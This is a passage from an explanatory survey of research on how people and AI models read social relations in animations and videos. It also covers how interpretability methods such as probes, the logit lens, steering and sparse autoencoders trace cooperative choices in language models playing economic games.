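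Models tended to pick friendly lines even when these led to failure. They may have predicted that the other characters would respond well, or they may have picked friendly wording regardless of its consequences. Asking the models to predict each character's reply before choosing a line would help distinguish these explanations.

### Moving shapes

Readers of written cases learn from the text who is kind or greedy. In ordinary life, people often have to infer this from movement alone, and they can do so from very little information. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple moving geometric shapes, and viewers described it as a story about characters with motives.

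Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, study this ability with PHASE, a set of 500 computer-generated animations in the same style. Two trapezoids, the agents, move around a flat space with walls, a coloured landmark in each corner and circles that they can push or carry. The agents differ in size and strength and can see only part of the space. Each has one of 36 goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red landmark or keeping the other agent away from it. Together, the two goals determine the type of scene:

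| Type of scene | What the agents want | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | The same thing | Friendly |
| Independent | Different things that don't conflict | Neutral |
| Competing | To move the same object to different places | Adversarial |
| Opposing | One wants to stop the other from reaching its goal | Adversarial |

Of the two adversarial types, only the competing one would lose its conflict if there were a second circle. Competing agents bear each other no ill will, whereas the conflict in an opposing scene comes from what one agent wants for the other.

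Ying and colleagues showed 100 of the animations to 200 people, with 20 people rating each one. Viewers named the correct relation 89% of the time and the correct goal 78% of the time, although there were 36 goals to choose from. They also agreed closely with each other. When the researchers randomly split the viewers in half, the two groups' average answers correlated at 0.96 for relations and 0.92 for goals.

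Viewers might find computer-generated movement unnaturally easy or hard to read, so the researchers also had three people steer the shapes by keyboard. A separate group rated how humanlike the behaviour was on a five-point scale, and the steered shapes scored 4.06 compared with 3.98 for the computer-controlled ones.

### Inferring a relation by simulation

Ying and colleagues propose that people understand these scenes by imagining what agents with various goals would do and comparing this with what they see. Their program, SIMPLE, works the same way. Each hypothesis in SIMPLE specifies each agent's goal, strength and the weight it places on the other's success: 1 for wanting to help, 0 for indifference and −1 for wanting to hinder. These weights resemble the one discussed earlier, where valuing some fraction of a partner's payoff turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into other games.

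The program analyses an animation in five steps:

1. It proposes 15 hypotheses from simple clues. If an agent ends up near a landmark, or has been moving towards it, reaching that landmark is a likely goal.
2. It simulates each hypothesis. A planner chooses actions for both agents, given their goals and what they can see, and a physics engine calculates the resulting pushes, collisions and movements.
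3. It measures how far the simulated movements depart from the real ones. The smaller the difference, the more probable the hypothesis.
4. It picks a short stretch of the animation, favouring places where the simulation fits badly, and proposes a new hypothesis from that stretch. A standard statistical rule decides whether the new hypothesis replaces the old one. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 six times.
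5. It adds up the probabilities of all hypotheses that share a relation, whatever else they assume.

The third step uses a simple formula. If *D* is the total distance between the observed and simulated states over the whole animation, the likelihood of a hypothesis is proportional to

*e*^(−0.05 × *D*).

Suppose the agents drag a circle towards the red landmark. A simulation in which both want it there has a *D* of 20, and one in which the second agent wants it elsewhere has a *D* of 60. The ratio of their likelihoods is *e*^(−1) to *e*^(−3), or about 7.4 to 1. If both hypotheses seemed equally probable beforehand, the friendly one now has a probability of 88%.

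SIMPLE was about as accurate as people on relations in all four types of scene and on goals in three of them. Its probabilities correlated with the spread of human answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations, while no other model reached 0.6. One of the other models, a version without physics, used only facts such as whether an agent was touching a circle or standing on a landmark. In independent scenes, it identified neutral relations well but got only 35% of goals right.

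These results are good evidence that physics helps, but weaker evidence that people run simulations like SIMPLE's. SIMPLE appears to use the same simulator that generated the animations, an advantage that neither people nor the other models had. Ying and colleagues doubt that people do so much computation when they glance at a scene, and suggest that the brain runs rougher simulations and sometimes skips them altogether.

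### The tug-of-war error

The models differed most clearly on scenes of competition. In these scenes, the agents often become attached to the same circle and pull it in opposite directions, as in a tug-of-war. SocialGNN, a neural network that learns relations from labelled examples, classified none of these relations correctly and frequently misclassified the competitors as collaborators.

Simple mechanics explains why. Suppose that the red agent pulls the circle left with a force of 5 and the green agent pulls it right with a force of 3. The net force is 2 to the left, so the circle and both agents, which are attached to it, drift left together. If the agents instead cooperate and each pulls left with a force of 1, the net force is again 2 to the left, and all three shapes move exactly as before. A model that uses only positions, speeds and contact cannot distinguish the scenes at that moment,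 and two agents that move together with an object usually are collaborating.

Knowing the agents' strength helps distinguish collaboration from a tug-of-war. If they can pull with forces of 5 and 3, they could move the circle with a combined force of 8 when collaborating, but only 2 when pulling in opposite directions. Slow movement therefore suggests that they are working against each other. SIMPLE estimates strength as part of each hypothesis, so a simulation in which both pull the same way would move the circle too fast to match the scene well. Real tug-of-war scenes contain other clues, such as jerky changes of direction, and the agents' movements before they grab the circle may show where each was heading.

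In competing scenes, SIMPLE identified the relation 91% of the time but the goals only 59% of the time, whereas people identified the goals 76% of the time. In one scene, the green agent steals the blue circle from the red agent. SIMPLE detected the conflict but interpreted the competition as hostility. It inferred that the green agent's goal was to keep the circle from the red agent's landmark, when the goal was to get the circle to a different place.

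The published percentages are consistent with a test set that has only 11 competing scenes, so all these figures are imprecise. Even so, SocialGNN probably didn't fail by chance, because a model guessing randomly among three relations would get all 11 scenes wrong only about 1% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025 that accepts video, also did poorly. Ying and colleagues gave it each animation with a written explanation of the rules and a list of the possible goals. Its answers correlated with people's at below 0.6, and its accuracy was especially low in competing scenes. The researchers suspect that it lacks physical common sense, which fits the mechanics described above. They did not test whether it would do better if the prompt stated how strong each agent was.

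Newer models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this result doesn't establish what leading models can do now. More recent evidence comes mostly from open models on a different task. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 models in cooperative and competitive scenes where participants had to communicate without words. Most open vision-language models, which take both images and text, failed to give signals that pointed in a consistent direction. They also failed to act on clear signals.

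Changing the images made almost no difference to one small model, MiniCPM-8B. Another small model, InternVL-8B, gave better signals when it received no images. Both must have relied mainly on the text. A purpose-built system that explicitly tracks what others believe succeeded at both giving and using signals, so the task can be done.

### Teaching video models which scenes people find alike

Videos of real people show faces, hands and surroundings, which give a video model more information than shapes do. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested whether models organise such scenes as people do, using 250 three-second clips of two people in everyday interactions. On each trial, a participant watched three clips and picked the odd one out based on what the people were doing. The researchers used 49,484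 choices from 245 participants to build a table of how similar people found each pair of clips.

They then used the representational similarity analysis described earlier to compare this table with one built from each model's activations, and they report the squared correlation between the two. Because the human data are noisy, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.213. A language model given only one-sentence captions of the clips scored 0.134, higher than any of the existing video models.

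To improve the video models, Garcia and Isik trained them on the human choices for 200 of the clips. If people picked clip C as the odd one out of A, B and C, the training pushed the model's activations for A and B closer together than those for A and C, by at least a fixed margin. Periodically, a second training signal compared larger sets of clips with the whole human table. The training changed fewer than 2% of each model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The table shows the scores on the 50 clips the researchers held back, and how much of the gap to 0.213 the training closed.

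| Model | Before training | After training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 | 0.165 | 69% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 | 68% |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 | 54% |
| CLIP | 0.127 | 0.156 | 34% |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 | 29% |

Four of the five models overtook the caption model. To test whether captions could have produced the same improvement, Garcia and Isik trained another copy of V-JEPA 2.1 on similarities between captions instead of human choices. It reached 0.123, so captions alone produced about 60% of the improvement, and the human choices added information that the captions lacked.

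How much they added is uncertain. The test set contained only 368 human choices, fewer than two per pair of clips. Predicting those choices one at a time, the trained V-JEPA 2.1 got 70.65% right and the caption model 70.38%, a difference of one choice. The participants were also mostly young people at one American university, and other people might group the clips differently.

### Where people stand and which way they face

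Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, looked for the information that video models lack. They used the same clips and people's ratings of, for example, whether the two people in a clip were facing each other, communicating or physically acting together. Software estimated the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body. The researchers then compared how well these points and the activations of more than 350 image and video models predicted the ratings.

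They also reduced the body points to 12 numbers that give only each person's position and the direction they face. These numbers predicted people's ratings almost as well as all the points did, but without depth the correlation with the ratings fell by an average of 0.29. The next table shows, as differences in this correlation, how much better the body points did than the average model and how much the average model improved when the researchers added the 12 numbers to its activations.

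| What people rated | Body points compared with average model | Gain from adding the 12 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Facing each other | +0.25 | +0.29 |
| Communicating | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| Acting together physically | +0.27 | +0.08 |
| Distance between them | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| Size of the scene | +0.06 | +0.06 |

The advantage in the first column was statistically significant only for facing. The figures for acting together are puzzling, because the body points scored 0.27 higher than the average model, yet adding the compact version of the same information raised the score by only 0.08. The statistical method may have been poor at picking out 12 useful numbers from the many that a model produces. If so, the second column understates how much pose could help.

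Two people's positions and the directions they face are good clues to whether they are interacting, but poor clues to whether they are cooperating. Boxers, like dancers, stand close together and face each other. Garcia and Isik give the example of friends boxing for fun and strangers fighting angrily, which a caption can distinguish in a few words. Qin and Isik averaged each body point over the whole clip, which removed any information about how the people moved. They expect that judging motives and intentions will require more than position and direction.

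### Same labels, different computations

Garcia and Isik also tried their trained V-JEPA 2.1 on the PHASE shapes, which look nothing like the clips it had learned from. They left the model unchanged and trained a probe to read the relation from its activations. The table compares its accuracy on 100 animations with earlier results that they collected. (Their human figure is an older estimate than the 89% that Ying and colleagues found.)

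| System | Relations correct | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 83% | The animation |
| SIMPLE | 83% | Simulations of goals and physics |
| V-JEPA 2.1, trained on human choices | 81% | Pixels |
| SocialGNN | 76% | Exact positions and speeds |
| V-JEPA 2.1, before that training | 55% | Pixels |
| Guessing | 33% | Nothing |

The first three systems are almost equally accurate, but they almost certainly don't all work the same way. SIMPLE replays the scene under different assumptions about what the agents want, whereas V-JEPA 2.1 turns pixels into activations without explicitly simulating anyone's goals. High agreement on labels shows that a system has access to information that separates friendly scenes from hostile ones, but with only three labels, many different kinds of information could be enough.

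For V-JEPA 2.1, the result shows even less about how the model processes a scene, because the probe learned from 400 labelled PHASE animations. Training on human choices made the relation easier to read from the activations, but the model may not use it.

A model's mistakes are more informative than its overall accuracy. If competing scenes make up only 11% of the test, a model could get every one wrong and still score 89%. V-JEPA 2.1 improved most on adversarial scenes, but that category combines competing scenes with opposing ones, in which one agent may just chase or block the other. The model could therefore have learned to recognise a chase but still mistake a tug-of-war for teamwork.

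A stricter test would use pairs of animations with identical movement. In one animation, two small agents would work together to move a heavy circle slowly. In the other, two large agents would pull against each other, and the circle would move at the same speed. A model that relies only on motion would have to give both scenes the same label, while a viewer who considers the agents' strength could tell that only the small agents are cooperating.

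## How a choice to cooperate forms inside a language model

Two players can make the same move for different reasons. With an open language model, researchers can look for those reasons by recording the model's activations while it chooses, and then changing them. In *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did this with Llama-3-8B, the small 2024 model that almost always defected when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma. The current version of the paper corrects several results from an early version that appeared in May 2026, and the corrections show how easily these methods can mislead.

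For these measurements, the researchers wrote the game histories themselves instead of letting the model play. They also left out the formatting that normally marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt.

### Probing for the partner's behaviour

A probe multiplies each number in a list of activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, then

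P(partner has cooperated) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit a set of labelled prompts.

The current version's perfect probe scores, described earlier, could come from the wording of the game histories alone. Every line of a cooperative history recorded the opponent's move as "Cooperate", so a probe could score perfectly just by detecting that word.

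The early version used actual rounds of play and the harder task of identifying the partner's last move. Probe accuracy fell from 95.9% at the first layer to 54.8% at the last, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos inferred that later layers "consumed" the information. But each layer adds to a running sum, so the decline may only mean that what later layers added made the partner's move harder for a probe to detect.

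To test whether a probe is just detecting words, researchers can train a second probe on the information in the prompt, without the model. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) did this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played games with random payoffs and two options, A and B, against an opponent that chose A with a fixed probability the models had to infer. Probes on the models' activations recovered this probability fairly well, but so did probes on the prompt information, since the probability is close to a simple count of past moves.

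The result was different when probes had to identify the game's Nash equilibrium or which of two described types the opponent belonged to. Probes on the activations did better than chance at both, while probes on the raw information stayed near chance. The models had therefore worked something out from the payoffs and the history, rather than only copying the prompt. But they had trouble combining several steps. In the larger models, probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when each type had a single strategy, but less than 65% of the time when each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" ones.

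In round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from Llama 3.1 70B, and the moves in the middle were the hardest.

### Reading the choice layer by layer

A language model normally converts its activations into word scores only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion earlier, to find out which word the model would favour if it stopped there. If *h* is the activations after some layer, Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and *W* is the table that turns activations into scores, then

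scores = *W* × Norm(*h*).

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the scores *c* for "Cooperate" and *d* for "Defect" and turned them into a probability that ignores every other word:

P(Cooperate) = *e*^*c* / (*e*^*c* + *e*^*d*).

The researchers number Llama-3-8B's layers from 0 to 31. The readout favoured Defect up to layer 23, then shifted towards Cooperate. The probability of Cooperate relative to Defect reached 0.952 at layer 30, then fell to 0.393 at layer 31. Cooperate was therefore about 20 times as likely as Defect at layer 30 and about two thirds as likely at layer 31.

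In the two larger models examined this way, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, Cooperate stayed ahead through the last layer, and Llama-3-70B ended at 0.821. This matches how the models play when required to answer in one word: the larger ones cooperate and Llama-3-8B defects. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a "cooperative override" and argue that the models differ in whether the last layer reverses it.

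They also claim that ranking the models by the strength of this effect gives the same order as ranking them by how much they cooperate after step-by-step reasoning. Their results contradict this. After such reasoning, Llama-3-70B's distance from equilibrium was 0.00, which means both copies defected in every round. Llama-3-8B had a much weaker final readout for Cooperate, but its distance was 0.04, so it cooperated slightly more.

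The late rise disappeared when the researchers called the options Circle and Square, so the rise depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and not only on the payoffs.

The early version suggested that training on human feedback had probably created the override. To check, the researchers ran the lens on the base model, the version of Llama-3-8B trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. The readout for Cooperate passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and never fell back. The lean towards "Cooperate" therefore came before instruction training, which seems to have added the final correction. The researchers suggest that the lean comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they haven't tested this.

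### What an early readout means

The early version concluded that language models compute the equilibrium and then suppress it. The readouts favour Defect for three quarters of the network, but this alone doesn't show that the model has calculated that defecting gives a higher payoff. The prompt also stated that the equilibrium is for both players to defect, so the model could have taken the answer from the prompt. When the researchers replaced the familiar words with neutral ones and randomised the payoffs, the models mostly failed to find the equilibrium.

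The lens itself is also least reliable in the early layers, because it assumes that activations there already have the format of the last layer's. The tuned lens corrects for this by first training an adjustment for each layer:

tuned scores = *W* × Norm(*A* × *h* + *b*),

where *A* and *b* are chosen to bring the layer's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. In a 12-layer model, *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that the plain lens predicted the next word correctly 17.0% of the time at the eighth layer, and the tuned lens 24.6%. One layer before the end, the gap was only 2.9 points. If Llama-3-8B is similar, a tuned lens would be more likely to change the long early stretch of the curve than the peak at layer 30.

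Even a tuned lens can pick up default guesses. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used one on four models, including Llama-3-8B, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. The readout from the first layers was mostly very common words, and later layers replaced the large majority of these guesses. When Pythia-6.9B classified texts as positive or negative, the readout on average leaned towards "positive" until the last layer, regardless of the text. An early lean towards Defect could be a default of the same kind. In the early version of their paper, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found late swings in their other three games, including Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Nobody can cooperate in that game, so late swings aren't specific to cooperation.

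*PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the lens can also miss information a model relies on, because that information need not correspond to any highly ranked word. Researchers therefore have to intervene to find out which layers matter. Gupta and colleagues copied activations from a run on the sentiment task into a run on a multiple-choice question, a method called activation patching. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. When they patched a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead, because by then the activations determined which kind of answer the model would give. The same experiment on two Prisoner's Dilemmas with different partners would show at which layer the partner's history begins to determine the move.

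### Removing attention heads

A layer gathers information from earlier tokens through several attention heads, which work side by side. Ablation removes a component to see whether the output changes. In the simplest form, the experimenter sets a head's contribution to zero and lets the rest of the model run as usual:

effect = P(Cooperate) without the head − P(Cooperate) with it.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ranked the attention heads by how much they attended to the opponent's past moves, then tried to remove the top five, first one at a time and then together. In the early version, a programming error left every head switched on, so the experiment measured the unchanged model seven times. The researchers reported an effect of exactly 0.000 each time and concluded that the override was spread across the whole network. They later found the error themselves. In the current version, they first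 remove a whole layer's attention to confirm that the readout changes, then test single heads.

Removing the top-ranked heads still has little effect, but this is weak evidence that the override has no particular location. A head that attends to the opponent's moves does not necessarily raise the score for "Cooperate", so the ranking may have missed the heads that matter. Other components can also compensate when a few heads are removed, and the override may depend on the part of each layer that comes after attention, which this experiment did not change.

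### Steering and clamping

A direction in the activations might control the choice even if no single component does. Researchers usually find such a direction by taking a difference of means. They average the activations for prompts with cooperative histories, do the same for prompts in which the opponent defects, subtract the second average from the first and rescale the result to length 1. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, use a similar method to steer models towards altruism.

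An experimenter can use such a direction *v* in two ways:

steering: *h* becomes *h* + *αv*

clamping: *h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *cv*

Steering adds the same amount, *α*, of *v* to every activation, while clamping replaces however much of *v* an activation already contains with a fixed amount, *c*. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and cooperative histories average (4, 1) while defecting ones average (1, 5). The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *v* = (0.6, −0.8). Steering the activation (2, 2) with *α* = 5 gives (5, −2). This contains 4.6 of *v*, because (2, 2) already contained −0.4. Clamping (2, 2) with *c* = 5 gives (5.24, −2.32), which contains exactly 5 of *v*, as would the result from any other starting activation.

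In Llama-3-8B, the researchers steered at layers 20, 22 and 24, at every token of the prompt. Steering at −5 lowered P(Cooperate) from about 0.39 to 0.005, and steering at +10 raised it to 0.821. Clamping was gentler because it changed only the last token at layer 22. It moved P(Cooperate) from 0.000 at *c* = −30 to 0.925 at *c* = +30.

These figures describe the balance between two words, neither of which the model was about to write. Its most likely continuation began "Please respond with your answer" without intervention and "Please make a decision" with the clamp at +30. Neither move appears in the researchers' published eight-token samples, and at the strongest steering the model produced only repeated non-Latin characters. To show that the direction controls play, the researchers would have to apply it while the model plays with the normal formatting. That formatting matters because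 Llama-3-8B cooperated in only 2% of rounds in real play, far below its readout of 0.393. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the histories also differed.

### Is it a cooperation direction?

If a direction represents cooperation, researchers should get nearly the same direction when they extract it from new prompts. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the extraction with three new sets of prompts. The three resulting directions nearly matched each other but not the original. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means two directions are at right angles, the new directions had similarities of 0.98 or more with each other and between −0.011 and −0.016 with the original. Their similarity to the original is no greater than chance would predict, since two random directions in Llama-3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activations typically have a similarity about 0.016 above or below 0.

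The researchers also tested three random directions. The table shows P(Cooperate) under clamping.

| Direction | Clamped at −30 | Clamped at +30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| New prompts, first set | 0.048 | 0.081 |
| New prompts, second set | 0.020 | 0.506 |
| New prompts, third set | 0.034 | 0.206 |
| Random, first | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random, second | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random, third | 0.858 | 0.038 |

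The directions extracted from new prompts had much weaker effects than the original direction, and two of the three left cooperation well below its normal level even at +30. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge this and conclude that the extraction depends on the prompts, but that the original direction's effects are real.

Two of the three random directions moved the readout almost as much as the original did. The first moved it by 0.68 and the third by 0.82, compared with 0.925 for the original. They moved it the opposite way, but a random direction has no correct sign, so we can reverse it. When the first random direction is reversed, a push of 5 raises P(Cooperate) to 0.739 and a push of −10 lowers it to 0.006. The original is still the most effective of the seven directions. But if one random direction in three can steer the readout both ways, large pushes may shift the balance between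 the two words for reasons unrelated to cooperation. Comparing the original with hundreds of random directions would show how unusual it is.

In the stag hunt, pushing the model along the "cooperation" direction made it favour Hare, the choice that doesn't require a partner, whereas a general representation of cooperation should favour Stag. The direction had no effect in Matching Pennies, and only the most extreme settings had any effect in the Battle of the Sexes. The direction may move the model away from its usual answer, since Llama-3-8B normally defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma and chooses Stag in the stag hunt.

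The interventions show that a change at layer 22 can alter which of the two words Llama-3-8B ranks higher, but not that the model represents the situation as cooperative and chooses on that basis.

### From beliefs about a partner to a move

Sobotka and colleagues steered the models' estimate of what the opponent would do, using the weights of their probes as directions. They then checked whether the models' choices moved closer to the ones the models made when the opponent really behaved as the steered estimate predicted. In the repeated games, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the estimate therefore affected the models' choices, but not reliably.

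The models also made poor use of the information in their activations. In about 95% of games, a player who chose the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model did. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices more than the internal estimate did, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

This design can't distinguish poor reasoning from goodwill. In Sobotka and colleagues' study, the opponents ignored the model's earlier moves, so the model couldn't influence whether they cooperated later. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against such an opponent, defecting always earns the model more. A model that cooperated out of concern for the other player would therefore count as failing to act on its beliefs.

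### What would the human counterpart be?

Psychologists can follow a person's decision as it forms, though not layer by layer as in a language model. One method is to record the path of the mouse cursor as someone clicks on one of two answers. For example, when asked whether a whale is a fish or a mammal, people may move the cursor towards "fish" before clicking on "mammal".

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compared such measures with logit-lens curves. Some of their questions had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield. For each question, they calculated how strongly a model's layers favoured the wrong answer before the right one overtook it, and the layer after which the right answer stayed ahead. Some medium-sized models favoured the tempting city in their middle layers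 and the capital in their later ones. Across several tasks, measures taken from the whole curve helped predict people's accuracy, response times and mouse paths, beyond what the models' final answers predicted.

People can also take longer on problems that a model needs more layers to solve. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) grouped trials of a visual task by the layer at which a vision model solved them. Human response times rose by about 31 milliseconds per layer, with a correlation of 0.80. For reading, *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) found that early layers correspond best to how long people's eyes rest on a word, and later layers to a slower task in which people choose the next word.

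None of these studies involved a cooperative game, but mouse tracking would work well in one. If people who end up defecting first move the cursor towards the cooperative option, this would resemble Llama-3-8B's late rise and final correction. The model's rise disappears when the options have neutral labels, so renaming the options would then test whether the human drift disappears too.

Even a close match wouldn't mean that layers correspond to moments of thought. Hu and colleagues compare summaries of whole curves and don't pair particular layers with particular moments. A model runs through its layers in a fixed order for every token, and the early layers have incorporated little of the context. A readout that goes from Defect to Cooperate and back therefore doesn't represent a player changing their mind twice. A person can return to an earlier consideration as often as they like, but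 a model that answers in one word gets a single pass through its layers and would have to write more text to return to anything.

### Following the reasoning sentence by sentence

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studies DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds each, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included up to ten previous rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers cut it off and asked two multiple-choice questions: which of five types of opponent it was facing, and which move it would make.

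The answer about the opponent usually settled before the answer about the model's own move. It stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat, which copies the player's last move. The answer about the model's move settled at about 98%. Changes in the answer about the opponent also predicted later changes in the answer about the move better than the reverse. The instructions may have produced this order, because they told the model to think about what its opponent was likely to do and then about which action served its long-run interest.

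Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas the model hadn't written down, using a variant of the logit lens that estimates which words an activation makes more likely to appear later. In one game, "exploit" appeared among the top candidates 605 tokens before the model wrote it. The researchers didn't test whether removing such ideas would change the model's move.

Their published figures also give the probability of cooperating before the model had written anything and after it had finished:

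| Opponent | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Chooses at random | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Always defects | 0.66 | 0.06 |

Before the model reasoned, the opponent made almost no difference to its choice, although the prompt included the opponent's recent moves. The model leaned towards Cooperate against all four opponents, perhaps because of the words used for the options. After reasoning, it treated the opponents differently, but it also exploited the one that always cooperated and mostly defected against the one that would have returned its cooperation.

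This mistake lost the model points against tit-for-tat. After a round of mutual defection, a player who switches to cooperating gets 0 once and 3 in each later round, for an average total of 0.7 × 3 / 0.3 = 7 points. Continuing to defect yields an average of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model's final answer misidentified tit-for-tat, it had given the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Some of these errors were hard to avoid, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks the same as an opponent that always defects. The model could tell them apart only by cooperating and seeing how the opponent responded.

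## Internal features for generosity, forgiveness and expectations of others

The "cooperation direction" in Llama-3-8B pushed the model towards Hare in the stag hunt, so it can't have been a general representation of cooperation. Other researchers have looked for patterns that make a model more generous or more forgiving in many situations. Several start with the dictator game, where giving earns nothing in return, then test whether the pattern they find also changes choices elsewhere.

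### Splitting activations into features

Each number in an activation usually helps to represent many unrelated things, which makes the raw numbers hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a sum of features. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength, and most strengths are zero for any given input. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the standard formulas. If *x* is the activation, an encoder computes the strengths *f*, and a decoder uses them to build an approximation *x̂*:

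*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants *b*₁ and *b*₂ to make *x̂* close to *x* while keeping the strengths small:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* × (sum of the strengths).

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can represent the activation (3, 4) exactly as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours using the third feature alone. Some autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

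The autoencoder learns features without labels. Researchers name them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them or the words they make more likely. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats features as probes without known labels, and warns that they may not be a complete list. A feature's name, like a probe's, can be wrong. For example, a "generosity" feature might respond only to the word "generous".

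### Swapping features between a generous and a selfish run

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, applied this tool to Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model to divide $100 with another player and to reply with only a whole number, the amount it gave away. In the prompt, they described the model as a "generous" decision maker, a "selfish" one or, in the neutral version, just a decision maker. They calculated average giving from the probabilities of the model's most likely answers.

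| Prompt | Share given |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 46.4% |
| Generous | 49.1% |
| Selfish | 22.1% |

People give about 28% on average, so the model gave more than people by default and slightly less than them when told to be selfish. The word "generous" raised the model's giving by only 2.7 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24.3. The selfish persona therefore accounts for nine tenths of the difference between the two personas, and features that separate them may have more to do with selfishness than with generosity.

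To find those features, Zhang and colleagues searched about 8.4 million of them across the model's 32 layers. They scored each feature by how far the activation at the end of the prompt moved along the feature's direction *d* when "generous" replaced "selfish":

score = (*h*(generous) − *h*(selfish)) · *d*.

They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, which changed the sum of money, used synonyms such as "egoistic", or reworded the task. They kept the features that were among the highest-scoring in every version and always pointed in the same direction, then chose the top 2,048. Most were in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

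The researchers then used activation patching to test whether these features affect the choice. They ran the model on the selfish prompt but replaced the strengths of the chosen features with those recorded on the generous prompt. In the small example above, suppose the selfish prompt produces a strength of 2 for the first feature and 1 for the third, which gives the activation (2.6, 0.8), and the generous prompt produces a strength of 5 for the third. Patching only the third feature keeps the first at 2 and changes the activation to (5, 4). The prompt still contains the word "selfish", so any change in giving must come from the patch.

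Patching all 2,048 features moved giving strongly towards the other condition, whichever prompt the researchers started from. To find out which kinds of features mattered, they counted how often each was active on 180 benchmark questions. Half the questions required several steps of reasoning, as in arithmetic word problems, and the rest required more direct associations, such as judging whether a film review was positive. The researchers labelled 328 features "System 2" and 327 "System 1", psychologists' names for deliberate and automatic thinking. The table shows how much giving fell when they patched selfish values into the generous prompt.

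| Features patched | Fall in giving (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Tied to deliberative tasks | 10.3 |
| Tied to associative tasks | 1.0 |
| Same number of random unclassified candidates | 0.6 |

Zhang and colleagues see a parallel with the theory that people need self-control to override selfish impulses, which conflicts with the claim that cooperation is intuitive. They also warn that their labels don't show that the model has two human-like ways of thinking. A simpler explanation for the gap is that the dictator game requires a numerical answer, and the deliberative benchmarks are full of numbers while the associative ones mostly aren't. One of the deliberative features makes the words "split" and "50" more likely, and another does the same for "zero" and "0". Such features could affect any numerical answer, and the model answered without writing out any reasoning.

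Labels like "deliberative" have failed in other tests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features, the researchers were able to write unrelated text that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

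Features also affect one another. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) removed various combinations of features in 18 settings. In every setting, they ranked the effects of new combinations more accurately when they allowed for interactions between pairs of features than when they only added up individual effects. The associative features in Llama-3.1-8B might therefore contribute more than 1 point when other features change with them.

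### One direction in several games

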